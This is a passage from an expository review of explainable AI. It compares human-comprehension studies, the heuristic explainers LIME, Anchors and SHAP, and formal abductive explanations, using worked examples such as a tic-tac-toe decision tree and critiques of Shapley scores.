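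In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned from decision trees to recognise suspected cancer cases that need further testing. How well they understood a tree was correlated with its characteristics, so the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to choose between trees. On a second dataset, about Crohn's disease, choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification.

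Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of length in a more controlled experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote rule sets by hand that recommended recipes or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the recommendation, checked whether a given one was correct, or said whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. The rule sets had between two and ten lines. Some contained intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several rules used. These combinations were either given a name or written out each time.

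| Change | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing the concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| "What if" question instead of prediction (length experiment) | 21.0 | 13.7 |

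Lengthening an explanation from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repetition had no significant effect in either. New concepts slowed people much more, and giving those concepts names made people slower, although one might expect names to help. An abductive explanation lists features that the model already uses and introduces no new concepts, so it avoids what slowed people most in the experiment.

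None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions took longer instead of producing more errors. They analyzed 367 of the 900 people they recruited, having excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task fairly well, and a longer rule set might have done more than slow the others by a few seconds.

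The type of question had a clearer effect. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a "what if" question were about a quarter of those for a prediction question when the topic was medicines, and under a fifth when it was recipes. This was despite the fact that someone guessing would get half of the "what if" questions right. These questions changed only one fact at a time. To see that x1, x2 and x4 are all redundant on the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), a reader has to consider changing them together, which is harder. This evidence is indirect, but it makes the guess in *No silver bullet* more plausible. People who can easily run a small model may still be poor at working out which of its inputs mattered.

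### Different formats and different readers

The form of a model also matters, even when its content is the same. Lage and colleagues summarise several older comparisons. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and co-authors found that people doing a credit-scoring task preferred decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and were more accurate with them than with the other kinds of model. A 1992 study of games had found a preference for trees over tables. Lakkaraju and co-authors reported that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists, which fits the earlier examples of how hard rule lists are to explain.

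Differences between participants may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict the actions of a software agent. Those who saw its policy as a tree got about 1.2 more answers right than those who read a description in words. But among participants with little computing experience, those who read one version of the text got about 2.2 more answers right than those who saw the tree. People also preferred the text, including those who predicted worse with it, so preference is a poor measure of how well an explanation helps people predict.

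Interviews in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, suggest why trees put people off. Several participants did not want to see even a tree with two features and two levels when they first opened the program, and one compared it to a program running. Another, who was looking at house prices, wanted the tree to show only where their own house fell. This participant was in effect asking for the path their house took through the tree. Researchers who work on formal explanations consider such paths too long, though they are much shorter than the whole model.

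### Noticing a bad prediction

Rudin's case for readable models depends partly on readers noticing what a model leaves out, as she expects judges would with a readable COMPAS. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

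One group of participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another had a model that used eight features. Within each group, some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the rest saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions on all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

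People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, as advocates of simple models promise. Lipton calls this property of a model simulatability. People who could see all eight weights of the larger model guessed worse than even those who saw no weights, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. However, the two-feature model with visible weights did not lead to better decisions. Participants followed it no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although they would have done better, on average, to accept the model's predictions unchanged.

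The models overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because they added $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there were. The least expected result was that participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. In the two-feature version, they could see both the number of bedrooms and that the model did not use it, so they had the information they needed to notice the omission. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

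The next two experiments suggest why. When participants had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights did no worse than the others. In the last experiment, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, designers can keep the simple model and show its details later, or only on request.

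This result is a problem for the argument that readers of a simple model will notice what it leaves out, but the evidence has limits. The participants were laypeople doing a short online task for a few dollars at most, and the model was linear, so a tree might have given different results. They also used the model on one apartment at a time. The researchers found the apartments the model would misprice by reading its weights in advance and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Rudin's argument seems to work for someone who studies the model before anyone uses it, but much less well for someone who has to use it on one case after another.

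### Taking details out of an explanation

All of this concerns whole models, or rule sets that work like models. A search found no experiments that show people abductive explanations or compare these explanations with tree paths. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) comes closest. It shortened explanations by logical means and measured the effect on people.

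Participants saw two examples with explanations, such as why a cactus grows slowly, and then classified six new cacti without any help. They did the same for flowers and mushrooms. One group read the full explanations. The second read explanations in which the researchers had merged details that lead to the same result, so "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". The third read explanations with irrelevant details removed, and the fourth read explanations with both changes. The sample was small, at 99 people according to the paper (the group sizes add up to 97), and only 15 were in the third group.

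Merging details made people more accurate than full explanations did, with or without removal. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than the groups with full explanations or merging alone, which suggests that removal saved time. The study does not report a significant gain in speed for removal alone, but a study with 15 people could easily miss one. Neither change significantly affected participants' confidence or how useful they found the explanations.

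The study's notion of irrelevance only partly matches the formal notion of redundancy. The rule for cacti accepts any number of arms and spines, so "many arms" and "few spines" in the full explanation are redundant in the formal sense. But in the paper's flower example, the rule for having a scent requires spiky leaves, and Saribatur and colleagues remove this condition because every flower in the example has them. An abductive explanation would keep the condition unless a domain constraint ruled out flowers without spiky leaves.

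Merging also has a formal counterpart in inflated explanations, which replace a single value with a set of values. Merging improved accuracy and removal did not, even though an inflated explanation has as many features as before. Part of the gain may come from extra information, since someone who reads "water or mud" learns about flowers that "water" doesn't cover. Even so, researchers working on formal explanations might help readers more by widening the values in an explanation than by removing its last redundant feature.

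### What a short explanation leaves out

Researchers who work on formal explanations accept that irreducible explanations can still be too long. Izza and four co-authors, in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), warn that such explanations may exceed human cognitive limits, and cite George Miller's 1956 paper on how few items people can hold in mind. On a dataset of spam emails, they reduce the average explanation from ten features to five by accepting a guarantee that can fail on up to 5% of inputs. Miller's limit is a weak reason for this trade, because it applies to working memory, and someone with a written explanation can look at it again. One item can also contain several letters or words. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to most people but three to anyone who recognises the CIA, the FBI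 and the NSA.

There are also reasons to keep a redundant feature. The explanation x3=1 and x5=1 for the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) leaves out the centre, the most important square in the tree because an X there guarantees class 1 by itself. A reader who sees only this explanation cannot tell whether the model ignores the centre or the centre makes no difference on this board. A clinician whose two-item explanation omits blood pressure would have the same doubt. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which complete explanations were important for understanding accurately how the system worked. They also cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance on the system, while short or absent explanations reduced trust but prevented over-reliance.

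The norms of ordinary conversation support the formal approach of leaving out redundant features. People expect a speaker to say as much as is needed and no more, as the philosopher Paul Grice described, so mentioning a redundant feature implies that it mattered. Mueller and colleagues infer from Grice's work that choosing what to leave unexplained is critical. However, labelling a path with words such as "the program checked these in order" might prevent much of the misunderstanding without removing any features.

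A feature that seems out of place can also be a useful warning. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a digital assistant gives directions and explains them with a highlighted path through a decision tree. If the path includes an irrelevant test, such as one for rush-hour traffic, the participant should ignore the advice. If that test is also redundant in the formal sense, an abductive explanation would remove it, and the participant would lose the warning. Keeping a redundant test can be dangerous too, as in the meningitis tree from the beginning, where the redundant symptom hid the fault.

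A simple experiment could compare the two kinds of explanation by showing tree paths to one group and abductive explanations to another, then asking both groups "what if" questions about the same boards. On (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the group shown the pair x3 and x5 should find it easy to say that an X in the centre would change nothing. They might do badly on the board where X holds all four corners. If the explanation is again x3 and x5, many people would probably expect the class to change when X loses the bottom-right corner, but it stays the same because X still holds the top-left corner on the same diagonal.

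## Heuristic explanations and how they fare when checked

Software can prove something about a model only if it has a complete logical description of it. Many people who want an explanation don't have one. A bank, for example, may rent its credit model from a company that keeps the details secret. Some published models are also too large for logical reasoning. The most popular explanation programs avoid both problems by treating the model as a black box. They send it inputs, collect the predictions and build an explanation from those. Researchers call these programs *model-agnostic*, and the best known are LIME, Anchors and SHAP.

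These methods don't require access to the model's internals, but they can also be run on a model whose workings are known. The tic-tac-toe tree is useful for checking their explanations because the correct ones are easy to work out.

### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the instance and classifies each one with the black box. It then fits a simple model to these classifications, giving more weight to copies that resemble the instance. The simple model is usually linear, and its weights are the explanation. It uses only a few features, and the user chooses how many.

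LIME is meant to fit the model well near the instance, but what counts as "near" is a setting, and the explanation can depend on it. On the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the only abductive explanation is x3=1 and x5=1. Suppose LIME's copies change each square with probability one half, so that near and distant boards count equally. With enough copies, the centre gets a weight of 0.44 (ignoring signs) and each corner gets 0.19. A user who asks for two features will get the centre and one corner, and no such pair fixes the prediction. If the copies instead change each square with probability one tenth, the bottom-right and top-right corners get 0.74 each, the centre gets 0.17 and the other two corners get 0.08, so the top two features are the correct pair.

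Both sets of weights describe the same tree accurately, one over the whole feature space and the other near the board. Sampling error doesn't cause the difference between them, though a real run would also have some sampling error.

### Anchors

A linear model does not tell the user how far from the instance it still holds. The same three researchers designed Anchors to deal with this. It returns a rule, such as "if x3=1 and x5=1, then class 1", with an estimate of how reliable the rule is. This estimate is the rule's *precision*, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same class as the instance:

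Precision(r) = E[ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ], with z drawn from the inputs that satisfy r.

A rule that lists every feature value has perfect precision but is useless, since it covers only the instance being explained. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of the method, therefore looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough. Later versions look for the rule with the greatest *coverage*, the share of inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025), which tries to speed up the method by reusing rules, also seeks the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

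The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. For each candidate rule, it draws inputs that satisfy the rule, runs the model on them and counts how many keep the original class. It draws more inputs for candidates that are hard to tell apart, and stops once there is enough statistical confidence that a rule meets the threshold.

On the tic-tac-toe tree, with all boards equally likely, the empty rule has 78% precision, because 25 of the 32 boards get class 1. The rule "x3=1" reaches 87.5%, and "x3=1 and x5=1" reaches 100%. With the default threshold of 95%, Anchors should find the correct pair. With a threshold of 85%, it could stop at "x3=1", which covers twice as many boards but is wrong on two of the 16.

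A rule's measured precision is approximate for two reasons. First, the program tests the rule on only a sample of inputs. A rule that fails on 3% of inputs has about a one in twenty chance of passing a hundred draws without a failure. Second, the program draws the sample from a distribution that it usually builds from the training data. A precision of 95% means that the rule holds for 95% of the inputs the program generates, which may differ from those the model receives in use.

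### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gives every feature a score instead of selecting a few, an approach called *feature attribution*. The scores are based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average output.

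The calculation needs a *value function* (or characteristic function), which says what any subset of the team could achieve by itself. For a set of features S, the usual choice is φ(S), the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. With m features, the score of feature i is

Sv(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ].

If we fix the features at the instance's values one at a time, the average output can change at each step. The formula defines feature i's score as the change when we fix feature i, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the features.

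The classifier "x1 and x2" assigns the input (1, 1) to class 1. The average output is 1/4 when neither feature is fixed, 1/2 when only one is, and 1 when both are. Whichever feature comes first raises the average by 1/4, and the other raises it by 1/2. Each feature is equally likely to come first, so each scores 3/8. The scores add up to 3/4, the difference between the prediction, 1, and the average, 1/4. Shapley scores always add up to this difference. They also give equal scores to interchangeable features and 0 to any feature that never changes the value function.

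For the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the exact scores are 0.25 each for the bottom-right and top-right corners, −0.15 for the centre and −0.07 each for the other two corners. The two features in the abductive explanation have the highest scores.

Exact scores are rarely available for real models. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, and each requires an average over all the inputs that share the fixed feature values. The general version of the SHAP program samples some of the subsets and fills in the unfixed features with values from background data. A special version for trees avoids sampling the subsets but still requires a choice about how to average over the unfixed features. Complaints about SHAP can therefore concern either the approximation or the exact scores being approximated, and the two need separate evidence.

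### Checking the chosen features

The most direct test of a heuristic explanation is to check whether the features it names are enough to guarantee the model's prediction. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran this test on models trained with XGBoost, a popular program whose models add up the scores of many small trees. Each model had 50 trees per class, with a depth of three. They translated the models into logic, took an explanation from LIME or Anchors, and used a solver to check whether any input with the same values on the named features gets a different class. They did this for every distinct instance in five datasets.

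| Dataset | Instances | LIME: not sufficient | Anchors: not sufficient | LIME: abductive | Anchors: abductive | Mean features, Anchors | Mean features, abductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
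| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The remaining explanations were sufficient but contained a redundant feature. Across all five datasets, about 61% of LIME's explanations and 64% of Anchors' were insufficient. Anchors seems to do badly when it includes too few features (see the last two columns). On the German credit data, an abductive explanation needs nine of the 21 features on average, but Anchors stops after about two. On the lending data, most predictions depend on one or two features, and Anchors nearly always finds them.

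A smaller example from the same paper shows such a failure. A model sorts animals into seven classes, with one tiny tree for each class, and correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The Anchors explanation is that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth and has no fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The explanation also includes hair and teeth, which the model doesn't test for, and omits tail and venom, which the model uses to separate the viper from the toad.

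The solver can also repair such an explanation. It runs the deletion algorithm but tries to remove the faulty explanation's features last, so they are the most likely to stay. For the pit viper, it keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops the other two conditions, and adds that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers or legs. Checking an explanation took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Repairing one took under half a second on four of the datasets and about eight seconds on the German data.

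These results make LIME look worse than it should, because it produces feature weights with no claim that the top few features guarantee anything. The researchers had to turn the weights into a set, which they did by giving LIME the number of features in a known abductive explanation. The test is fairer to Anchors. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that the method's inventors defined an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features do not matter. Taken literally, this defines a sufficient set, so one counterexample is enough to refute an anchor.

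A rule with a stated precision of 95% may fail on one input in twenty, so testing that figure requires counting the failures. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), by Narodytska, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and others, did this for a neural network simple enough to translate into logic. It used an approximate counting program with a proven error bound to estimate how many of the inputs that satisfy an Anchors rule get the predicted class. Marques-Silva reports that the chance of a wrong class was significant. Iser, in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024), takes the study to show that the precision estimates from Anchors are unrealistically high.

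Any such count depends on which inputs one includes. If Anchors estimates precision on inputs that resemble the training data and the checker counts every combination of values, their results can differ even if both are correct. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* partly addresses this problem by running Anchors on decision trees with its usual sampling and again with uniform sampling, which matches the formal definition. Anchors did not produce explanations that were both precise and short with either method. The paper also criticizes the explanations for often containing features that the tree never tested on the instance's path. This is weaker evidence against Anchors, because a valid abductive explanation can also contain such features, as {3, 5} does on the four-corner board.

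Marques-Silva accepts that the figures for XGBoost assume every combination of values can occur. He adds that later work, which first inferred the possible combinations from the data, found less negative results on average. The error rates in the table may therefore be too high, but the rule for the pit viper fails even on a real case from the dataset.

Abductive explanations of naive Bayes classifiers can be listed quickly, which allows a different kind of comparison. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) computed up to a million of them for each instance, and about 29,000 on average. It then checked whether SHAP and Anchors, LIME's successor, picked the features that occur most often in them. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), the match was not strong, and SHAP and Anchors were slower. But how often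 a feature occurs in abductive explanations is only one measure of its importance, and the 2020 paper calls that measure heuristic too.

All these measurements come from Marques-Silva and his collaborators, and most are several years old. The newer goal in *MAnchors* still allows a rule to fail on some inputs, so there is no reason to expect a faster version of Anchors to do better on a test for sufficiency.

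### When exact Shapley scores mislead

The case against SHAP is more fundamental because it does not depend on sampling errors. It concerns irrelevant features, which occur in no abductive explanation of the prediction. Here are the exact Shapley scores for two boards of the tic-tac-toe tree.

| Square | X holds bottom right and top right | X holds all four corners |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −0.150 | −0.077 |
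| Top left | −0.067 | 0.074 |
| Bottom right | 0.251 | 0.074 |
| Bottom left | −0.067 | 0.074 |
| Top right | 0.251 | 0.074 |

People usually rank features by the absolute value of their importance scores. On the four-corner board, this puts the centre first, so someone who trusted the ranking would look first at the one square that cannot affect this prediction as long as the corners stay as they are.

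*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with a larger gap. Its classifier has four yes/no features and predicts class 1 exactly when x1=0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. The instance (0, 0, 0, 0) gets class 0. Its only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4}, since the class is 0 whenever those three features are 0, whatever x1 is. But x1 scores 0.172, while the other three score −0.120 each.

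Before any feature is fixed, the average output is 3/16. Fixing x1=0 doubles it to 3/8, because class 1 is possible only when x1=0. The score for x1 includes this increase, even though the prediction is class 0 and x1 did not contribute to that prediction.

The feature x1 has no part in either fixing or changing the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore reject the defence that the scores' differing signs show x1 pushing towards class 1 and the other features towards class 0. To find cases where the signs agree, they also computed the exact scores for every instance of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 61.7% of the functions, and did so with the same sign in 11.7%.

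Those percentages count a function if the problem occurs on even one of its 16 instances, so the share of instances affected is smaller. The paper found 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outscoring a relevant one among more than a million instances, so at most about one instance in ten has the problem. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 1,664 instances, or 0.16%. Most of these functions are also nothing like a model that anyone would train. The count proves that the problem is not confined to one example, but it doesn't measure how often SHAP users would encounter it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking also occurs for functions with any number of yes/no features.

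*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that even exact Shapley scores can be 0 for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a simple example. A regression tree with two yes/no features predicts 1 whenever x1=1, 1.5 for (0, 1) and −0.5 for (0, 0). For the input (1, 1), x1=1 alone guarantees the prediction of 1, yet x1 scores 0 and x2 does not.

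| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1.25 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |

If x1 comes first, it raises the average by 0.25, and if it comes second, it lowers it by 0.25. The two movements cancel, so the only feature that matters scores 0. The irrelevant x2 raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so it scores 0.25. (The paper counts a change of up to 0.5 in the output as no change at all, which is slightly too generous, because 1.5 would then count as the same prediction and x2=1 would be sufficient as well. The example works with any smaller tolerance.)

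### Whether Shapley scores answer another question

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to a possible defense of SHAP, that sufficiency and Shapley scores measure different things, so a disagreement between them discredits neither. It argues that the most important feature for a prediction can score 0, which is misleading under any sensible interpretation of the scores. It also points to claims made for the method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley's idea to classifiers before SHAP existed, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

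That last argument depends on what "influence" means. Shapley's axiom gives 0 to a feature that never changes the value function, whatever else is fixed. The centre of the tic-tac-toe board does change it, because learning that X does not hold the centre lowers the average output from 78% to 56%. It is reasonable for a score about average outputs to reflect this. The centre has no influence only in the formal researchers' sense that it makes no difference once enough corners are fixed. The axiom is true, but the sentence that explains it to users overstates what it guarantees.

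The scores therefore measure how far each feature value moves the model's expected output, averaged over what else one might already know. This is a sensible thing to ask about a prediction, but few users of a feature ranking are asking it. The defence works well for the centre square but badly for the score of 0, because a person who sees that score will conclude that the feature can be ignored. In the two-feature tree this is false, since changing x1 from 1 to 0 raises the prediction from 1 to 1.5.

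The SHAP program's approximation of the exact scores is also a problem. Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between the two in their experiments. If that holds widely, arguments about what the exact scores mean may matter less to users than they seem to, because the program doesn't provide those scores. The models tested were small enough for an exact calculation, so the results are weak evidence of how close the approximation is on large models.

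### Repairing the scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. Within a year, Létoffé and colleagues, including both of them, argued instead that Shapley's method of sharing out credit is sound and that all the known failures come from the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats this diagnosis and builds on the repair to the value function.

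The repair replaces the average output φ(S) with a value function that is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets credit only in orders where fixing it completes a sufficient set. Political scientists have long measured voting power in the same way, by counting how often a party's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

On the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the new scores are 1/2 for x3 and x5 and 0 for everything else. On the four-corner board, each corner gets 1/4 and the centre gets 0. If X also holds the centre, the centre gets 7/15 and each corner gets 2/15, which fits because the centre is now enough by itself, while corners are enough only in pairs. In the two-feature tree, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

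Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Renaming the classes or changing the numbers attached to them also leaves the scores the same, as does defining the scores through contrastive instead of abductive explanations.

These properties come with drawbacks. The new scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against the prediction. The value function also ignores how close a set comes to being sufficient. Fixing x3=1 gives class 1 on 14 of 16 boards, but the function assigns this set a value of zero, as it would a set that failed on one input in a million. The new scores are also NP-hard to compute for a class of logical circuits where the usual Shapley scores take polynomial time.

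For this reason the paper also proposes a change that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP program but replaces the model with one that outputs only whether an input gets the same class as the instance. On six small trees from an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, the ordinary program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the modified program never did. Huang and Marques-Silva had chosen those trees to show the problem, so 43 of 112 is not a typical rate. The modified program also lacks the guarantee, as its inventors acknowledge. If a yes/no classifier predicts class 1 for the instance, the replacement model is identical to the classifier, so the exact scores don't change. On the four-corner board, the centre would still rank first.

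### An impossibility theorem

Criticism of feature attribution also comes from outside formal explainability. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, examines whether attribution scores can tell a user how the model behaves near an input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise a credit score.

The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of other models, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

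With a single feature, completeness alone shows the difficulty, because it requires the feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average. Suppose two credit models both predict 0.6 at an income of 50,000 and both have an average output of 0.4. Income then scores 0.2 in both. But around 50,000, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls, since neither the prediction nor the average depends on the slope there. Someone who sees only the 0.2 can't tell which model it came from. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features by adding up one-feature models of this kind.

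Therefore, no rule for reading such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about local behaviour. A rule that is better at recognising models in which more income helps will be correspondingly worse at recognising those in which it doesn't.

This rules out a general guarantee, but the scores could still be informative for a model known to be simple, such as one in which higher income never hurts. Anyone who wants to know whether a higher income would help can also simply enter a slightly higher income and look at the prediction. Bilodeau and co-authors recommend this approach of deciding what question the explanation should answer and then testing the model on it directly.

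The theorem does not apply to LIME, whose weights need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, or to the repaired scores of Létoffé and colleagues, which are not linear. It also does not apply to abductive explanations, because they are true-or-false claims about the model rather than scores.

### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin makes a broader argument against explaining black boxes at all. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would compute the same function, so people could use it in place of the model. Any explanation that people need in addition to the model must therefore disagree with it on some inputs. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person given an explanation cannot tell whether their own case is in that 10%.

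This is a strong argument against a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME's linear model is a surrogate that only has to be accurate near the instance, but it can be wrong there too, as the choice of neighbourhood on the tic-tac-toe board showed.

But an explanation doesn't have to imitate the model. The statement "every board with x3=1 and x5=1 gets class 1" is true of the tic-tac-toe tree without exception, but it covers only eight of the 32 boards, so it couldn't replace the tree. Rudin treats an incomplete explanation as if it were an incorrect one. A proved statement about one prediction can leave out other inputs, whereas a surrogate has to give an answer for every input.

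Her objection still applies if the proof is about the wrong model. Iser describes a program called Asteryx that samples a black box near the instance, trains a random forest on the samples, and computes exact explanations of the forest. The proof holds only for the forest, so the explanation can be wrong about the black box if the two models disagree.

Rudin also complains that explanations often leave out so much that they make little sense, and formal explanations can have the same fault. She would say that people should get the whole model along with the explanation, which is easy to do for a model as small as the tic-tac-toe tree.

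### What the heuristics still offer

Heuristic programs need only the ability to query the model. A journalist or regulator investigating a company's scoring system may have no other access, and in that case a formal explanation is impossible. Iser notes that sampling methods work with any kind of model because they only query it, and that they lack guarantees for the same reason.

Heuristic methods also run on models of any size. This advantage has shrunk, since Iser reports that some exact programs for tree ensembles are now faster than Anchors. But Marques-Silva acknowledged in 2024 that computing abductive explanations for medium-sized and large neural networks had been a challenge since the field began.

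Sampling can prove that a rule is not sufficient, even without access to the model. A single input that satisfies the rule but gets a different class refutes it as conclusively as a solver would. Anyone who had run the pit viper's rule over the dataset would have found such a counterexample in the toad. Users of Anchors can check every explanation this way with almost no effort, though passing the check doesn't prove that a rule holds for inputs outside the data.

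Heuristic and formal methods work well together when the model is available. A heuristic program can generate a short set of features, and a solver can then confirm it, trim it or return a counterexample. On the lending data, 97% of the rules from Anchors needed no correction, and the check took a twentieth of a second. On the German credit data, nearly every rule failed, and the repaired explanations were about four times as long.

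## What a formal guarantee covers

An abductive explanation must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, including combinations that no real case could have, such as male and pregnant. This is probably the most serious objection to the definition, because a feature may stay in an explanation only to exclude cases that never arise, making the explanation longer than it needs to be for real cases.

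### Leaving out impossible inputs

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Suppose a model predicts class 1 exactly when a patient takes drug A but not drug B. For a patient on A alone, the abductive explanation contains both features, because the model would give class 0 to a patient on both drugs. But no such patient exists, and if we exclude that combination, taking A is enough to guarantee class 1.

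A rule that excludes impossible combinations is a *domain constraint*. Let C be the set of inputs that satisfy it. A set S is then sufficient under the constraint if

∀x ∈ C: [xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S] → κ(x) = c.

The only change from the earlier definition is that fewer inputs have to be classified as c. Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary abductive explanation therefore contains one that works under the constraint, so the shortest explanation never gets longer and can get much shorter. If x1=1 implies that 99 other features are also 1, an explanation with all 100 features may shrink to x1 alone.

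The definition treats impossible inputs as if they had the class we want to explain. If we gave them the other class instead, the explanation would have to exclude every impossible input as well.

Gorji and Rubin tried their definition on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The tree records age as seven yes/no features, one for each age group. For one patient in group 1, the path through the tree has five conditions: one each on the eyes, pupils, and movement, and two that rule out age groups 6 and 7. The condition on the eyes is redundant, which leaves four. Because every patient belongs to exactly one age group, "in group 1" can replace the two age conditions, leaving three. The version with four conditions is still a valid explanation, and it covers more patients because it applies to groups 1 to 5. Gorji and Rubin return both, since their definition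 gives no reason to prefer the shorter or the more general one.

Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. In a second case, a tree predicts who won a game of tic-tac-toe from which squares each player holds. On one board, X has the whole top row and O has the two bottom corners. The tree's prediction that X won has 8 explanations without constraints, 11 under the rule that no square holds both symbols, and 46 under the rule that the players alternate. One of the 46 is that three particular squares are empty and O holds the bottom-right corner. This is sufficient for the prediction in legal positions, but it leaves out the top row, which is how X won.

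### Explanations that depend on the constraint

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a constraint can make a feature sufficient for a prediction even if the model ignores that feature. Suppose a model ignores sex and assigns class 1 to everyone who is not pregnant. For a man, "not pregnant" explains the prediction. Given the constraint that only women can be pregnant, "man" explains it too.

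There can be a huge number of these superfluous explanations. In another of their examples, the model uses only the last feature, but a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features that all equal 1, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the prediction. That gives 184,756 ten-feature explanations, in addition to the single-feature explanation that describes what the model does.

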